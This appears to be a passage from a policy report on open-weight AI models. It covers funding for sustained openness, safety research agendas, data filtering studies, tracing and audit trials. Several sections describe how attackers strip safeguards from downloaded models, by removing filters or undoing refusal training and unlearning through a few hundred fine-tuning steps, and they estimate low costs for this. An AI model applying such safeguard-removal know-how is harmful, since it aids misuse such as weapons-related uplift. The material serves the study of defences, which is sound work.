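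The case for public money therefore looks strongest for hosting, data, tests and smaller models, and weakest for competing to train the largest ones.

### What sustained openness would look like

Few individual models will last, so a funder who wants openness to continue has to look at the whole project.

The first question is whether anyone releases a successor on terms at least as open. OLMo has reached its third generation, and Apertus has had a new version since 2025. BigScience ended without a second BLOOM, but developers later added languages to the model, and a follow-up project, BigCode, used the lessons of BigScience to build models for programming. BLOOM's training logs, which recorded what went wrong, also helped the team at the Allen Institute. Choksi and colleagues similarly conclude from their data that if a model will soon be out of date, knowing how its makers built it is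 worth more than permission to use it.

Someone has to receive reports of security faults, repair the code that runs the model, and publish new weights when the fault lies in the training. Software companies often announce how long they will support each version, and model developers could do the same. A funder could hold back part of a grant to pay for this work, since projects now typically spend nearly everything before release.

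Finally, the project should be able to survive the loss of its largest sponsor. That requires a second source of money, people outside the sponsor who know how to train the model, and access to the data. Baker wants publicly funded projects to have legal safeguards that keep their work available to the public after a takeover or restructuring. She also advises anyone who adopts a model whose development process isn't open to prepare an exit plan. For a clinic using gpt-oss, this could mean keeping its own test questions and patient-approved training examples, so it can fine-tune a different model if OpenAI never publishes another.

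## The research agenda: lasting safeguards and measures of public benefit

A clinic can plan for its model becoming outdated, but nobody yet knows how long the model's safeguards will last or whether the clinic's patients would do better with a closed model. Three groups have listed questions for researchers to answer next. Most of these questions address only danger or only benefit, but anyone deciding whether to release a model needs evidence about both.

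### Three agendas and the gap between them

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) sets out the agenda from the second Columbia Convening, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024 with more than 45 specialists. It treats safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model, and so concentrates on developers who build products with open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 technical problems, from choosing training data to tracing models after release. The third agenda is the eight-part roadmap that Smith and colleagues drew from their workshop on responsible openness.

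| Agenda | Main research questions | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia Convening | How communities can shape safeguards; better content filters; shared safety tools; risks from AI agents; harms missing from current lists | Pre-training, skilled attackers, wider effects on society |
| Casper and colleagues | Filtering training data; safeguards that resist tampering; tests of altered models; technical means of staged release; tracing | Governance, incident reporting, ways to speed up beneficial models |
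| Smith and colleagues | Measures of openness; evaluation; safety and usefulness; governance; inclusive design; infrastructure; funding; public benefit | Specific methods for making safeguards last |

In the Columbia agenda, François and colleagues focus on accidents and misuse by people with little skill because they think debates about openness neglect these everyday harms. They found no open benchmark for testing a model specifically on child safety, and the content filters they reviewed mostly handled English text in chatbots. Casper and colleagues leave such filters out of their list of technical problems because anyone who downloads a model can switch them off. The Columbia agenda is therefore more useful to a school that builds a homework helper, while Casper and colleagues' list is more useful to a developer worried about criminals.

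The research agendas for safety and the public interest barely overlap. Casper and colleagues leave governance and beneficial uses out of their paper, and François and colleagues leave out AI's effects on work, education and the environment, though neither group denies that these topics matter. Participants in Smith and colleagues' workshop wanted to know which properties, such as privacy, developers can realistically guarantee in an open model, but the roadmap proposes no way to keep a safeguard working after someone modifies the model. Casper and colleagues do ask whether safeguards damage harmless abilities, but researchers usually test this with benchmarks, which cannot show whether a model trained without virology data still helps a nurse with questions about flu vaccines.

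Developers have reported little work on most of the technical problems. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025. The developers of six reported choosing training data for safety, and only gpt-oss came with tests of what tampering could do. No developer reported tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Some may have done more than they reported, but Casper and colleagues think private companies have limited incentives to do this research.

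### Why missing knowledge lasts longer than suppressed knowledge

A developer can try to suppress dangerous knowledge after pre-training by teaching the model to refuse or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to make the model forget a topic. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have undone the best of these methods within several hundred steps of further training (a step is one adjustment of the weights), even where the inventors had reported much greater resistance. More resistant methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

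The likely reason is that suppression leaves most of the knowledge in place. Pre-training spreads what a model learns across billions of weights, and the short training that follows mainly changes which parts of that knowledge the model uses. Further training can reverse that change with little compute. A model that was never trained on the material has no knowledge of it to recover, so an attacker has to find suitable text and train the model on it.

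O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this explanation by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They filtered the training data to try to keep the models from learning information related to biological weapons. A keyword list first flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A small classifier then screened the flagged documents for removal, using less than 1% of the computing power that training took. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

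The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological threats. They first had to repair the test, because anyone could have scored 46% by always picking the longest answer. The filtered models scored much lower than an unfiltered one on the repaired test, but about as well on general subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles also failed to restore the knowledge, though it soon undid the safeguards added after training.

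The protection has clear limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when they supplied a scientific abstract with each question. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the topic, helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this sometimes raised the models' scores on the threat questions.

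Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost anywhere. Filtering is harder still in computer security, because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. Removing everything that made GLM-5.3 good at breaking into software would probably also remove what made it useful to Z.ai's security partners. Filtering can fail even in biology. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss as an example, and developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to say why it failed.

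### What the 2026 studies add

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid only the fragments of training documents that covered the unwanted topic, rather than discarding whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models small enough for the experiment have no dangerous abilities to remove. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents gave a factor of only about 30. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which eases a common worry that a model that lacks knowledge of a topic cannot recognise what it should refuse.

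The factor of 7,000 describes how little the model learned, but does not directly measure how hard it is to teach the model the filtered material later. Rathi and Radford found token filtering about ten times as robust to this later training as a leading unlearning method.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression during pre-training. They paused training at regular intervals to adjust the weights so that the model became worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to train the model on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. For a model with about 1 billion weights, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after the combined method, about 20 times as many.

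Even after a twentyfold increase, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion on which the model had trained. In ordinary English, it would be about 1.5 million words, or 15 long books. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the models on medical questions, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end.

Filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens here but lasted for hundreds of millions in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies defined failure differently. A model can probably learn to predict medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, long before it can answer hard questions. Glarou and Jaggi's small models also knew less medicine to begin with, so there was less to recover. Until researchers agree on what counts as failure, "ten times more durable" in one paper cannot be compared with "twenty times" in another.

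*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the most sobering result. Protein models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers, several of them from Britain's AI Security Institute, trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while they stayed about as good on other proteins. But most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, and further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance in models of every size, for at most about $80 of computing.

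Restoring the largest model took at least 30 times as much computation as restoring one a twentieth of its size, so the safeguard may become stronger as models grow. The other studies do not agree on this. In *DETER*, filtering alone was no more durable in the largest model than in the smallest, and Maiwald and colleagues note that Rathi and Radford's results point in the opposite direction to their own. This disagreement matters because nobody has published a comparable test on a model near the frontier.

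Filters also make mistakes, and a capable model may learn a lot from the documents they miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests an alternative that steers knowledge of a topic into a chosen part of the network during training, so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. When some documents were mislabelled, this method removed the unwanted knowledge with less damage to the model's other knowledge than filtering did. Maiwald and colleagues point out that such methods also give the developer two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one that it could publish.

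### The price of undoing a safeguard

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. This assumes that the attacker already has the right text and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble. The obstacle is much lower for viral proteins, since the sequences in the study came from a public scientific database.

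A developer therefore needs to know how much money, data and expert time it takes to regain an ability, and to compare that with what it takes to get the same help elsewhere. To measure this, a laboratory would train a near-frontier model with and without the filter. Outside teams would then try to restore the missing ability under tight security, with different budgets and no ready-made dataset. The laboratory would need to record each team's spending, hours, test scores and results on practical tasks.

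If a team with $10,000 succeeded within a week, the developer should treat the filtered model as if it had no filter. If a well-funded team failed, or spent more than the same work would have cost without the model, the filter could justify publishing weights that the developer would otherwise keep private. Comparing the same two models would also show how much the filter hurts honest users. In *DETER*, the damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine, was several times the damage to its general knowledge. University biologists could report whether they noticed the loss.

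### Tracing models and their descendants

Casper and colleagues describe three ways to follow a model after release. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights or behaviour that identifies the model. Heritage tests compare the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other. Proof of training uses cryptography to show that a developer followed a certain procedure, such as leaving out a class of data.

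Watermarks, heritage tests and proof of training are all immature. Ordinary adaptation can unintentionally erase a watermark. Heritage tests work when one model is derived directly from another, but are less reliable for merged models and models trained on another's outputs. Even a test that wrongly linked only 0.1% of unrelated models would produce about 3,000 false matches in a search of the 3 million models on Hugging Face. Proof of training could let a hospital prove something about its training data without showing the data to anyone, but it is far too slow for a model with billions of weights.

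The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares tracing to fingerprints in criminal investigations, which are useful even though a careful person can avoid leaving them. The institute's researchers think the main obstacle is getting hosting platforms to adopt the tools. Investigators also need access to a model to trace it, so they can identify one found on a seized computer or a public website, but not one that a gang runs in private.

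Even so, the safety and public-interest agendas could share most of their work in tracing. Researchers could use heritage tests to repair the broken licence records that Xu and colleagues found, and to count both the medical or minority-language models built from a release and the versions that strip its safeguards. They would need model files and download records from the platforms, plus a set of models with known ancestry to measure the tests' error rate. If stripped versions of a developer's last model made up a third of all downloads of its descendants within a month, the developer could no longer argue that refusals would hold back casual misuse of the next one.

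### What testers can see in the weights

When a hosted model doesn't answer a question about a pathogen, an outside tester often cannot tell why. The model may lack the information, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. The difference matters for a public release because anyone who downloads the model can remove the filter and probably the refusal training, but cannot supply the missing information. A tester who has the weights can run the model without the filter, fine-tune it and check its answers.

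Weights also reveal the probability the model gives to each possible output. François and colleagues note that some standard measures of accuracy require these probabilities, which certain commercial services do not provide. Researchers can use the weights to study the model's internal activity too. Google's Gemma Scope, for example, is a free set of tools that breaks the activity inside Gemma 2, an open-weight model, into parts that people can try to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute has said that some of its work on model transparency depends on open weights. Tse and colleagues add that security testers can imitate attackers more realistically when they have the tools attackers would have.

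None of this requires the weights to be public. The institute's researchers rank full-access audits and the choice of training data among the most important techniques for managing open-weight models, and a developer can arrange such an audit before release. Public weights have the advantage that testers generally don't need permission, but Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers hinder good-faith safety research with legal terms or technical obstacles.

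A trial could show how much access auditors need. A developer would plant known faults in several models, then give one group of auditors hosted access, a second the weights, and a third both the weights and the training data. Researchers would record the faults each group found, its false alarms and the hours it spent. If auditors with hosted access missed most of the serious faults, a clean report from a hosted-access audit should count for little in a decision to publish a model.

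### Measuring degrees of openness

Smith and colleagues want better measures of openness and want to know how communities, companies and governments value it. Existing indexes count published components, which reveals little about what each component lets people do. A developer could test this shortly before releasing a fully open model by randomly dividing 60 outside teams into three groups. The first would get the weights and documentation, the second would also get the code and a detailed description of the training data, and the third would get everything. Because the model would still be unreleased, teams could not download the missing parts.

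Every team would try to reproduce the developer's test scores, trace a known bias to its source, and improve the model in a neglected language. The organisers would record success, hours and computing costs. This would measure openness by the work outsiders can do. The results might well differ by task, since teams may need only the weights to improve the model in a neglected language but need the data to trace a bias.

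The result would inform the dispute over the Open Source AI Definition. If teams with the description traced the bias nearly as often as teams with the data, a hospital could keep its patient records private without making bias in its model much harder to trace. If 15 of 20 teams succeeded with the data and only 3 of 20 with the description, a developer who promised that outsiders could audit its model should publish the data or let auditors inspect it under supervision.

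### Measuring meaningful access

Download counts leave out people who never tried to get a model, and they don't distinguish a clinic from an automated script, so a study of meaningful access should start with the people a release is meant to help. For example, researchers could recruit 300 rural clinics that could use a model to translate leaflets for patients. They would offer a third of the clinics a free download, a third the download with a hosted version and a local support worker, and a third a closed service at the same price to the clinic. They would record how many clinics heard of the offer, got the model working, finished a real translation that a fluent speaker judged safe to hand out, and were still using the model six months later.

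The point at which clinics drop out shows what is missing. If most never get the downloaded model running, they need hosting or a smaller model. If they get it running but the translations are poor, somebody has to collect text in that language. Smith and colleagues' roadmap also mentions people with disabilities, so the researchers should check whether staff who use screen readers drop out earlier than others.

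Suppose that after six months 10% of the clinics given only the download were still using it, compared with 50% of those also given support and 50% of those given the closed service. A funder should then pay for support before paying for another model. A developer whose main argument for publishing a risky model was access for poor clinics would need a better one, because a subsidised service would give those clinics access without releasing the weights. If the clinics' connections were so bad that only a downloaded model worked, the argument for release would be much stronger.

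### Open against closed in one field

The roadmap calls for comparisons of open and closed models in different fields. Hospital computer security is a good place to begin, since the same ability can help and harm. Researchers would randomly assign volunteer hospitals to receive an open-weight model on their own machines, a closed model of similar ability, or neither. After a year, they would compare how many serious flaws each group had repaired, how quickly and at what cost, and how much sensitive code had been sent outside the hospitals. They would also have to count the hospitals that could not join because their rules forbid outside services, since those hospitals cannot benefit from the closed model.

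The trial would measure benefits to the participating hospitals but miss others, such as lower prices for closed services that compete with free models. It could not measure the harm, because attackers can use a public model against every group in the trial. To measure harm, researchers would need incident reports from before and after major releases, with forensic evidence of which models the attackers used. Without that forensic evidence, a rise in attacks after a release would only weakly suggest that the model was responsible, because criminals adopt other new tools at the same time.

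If the two models did equally well and few hospitals had to refuse the closed one, publishing the weights would help defenders little, and even modest evidence of extra attacks would justify a delay. If many hospitals could use only the open model, and repaired twice as many flaws with it as hospitals that had neither model, keeping the next model private would leave flaws unrepaired. The developer would then have to weigh those repairs against the attacks that investigators had traced to its last release.
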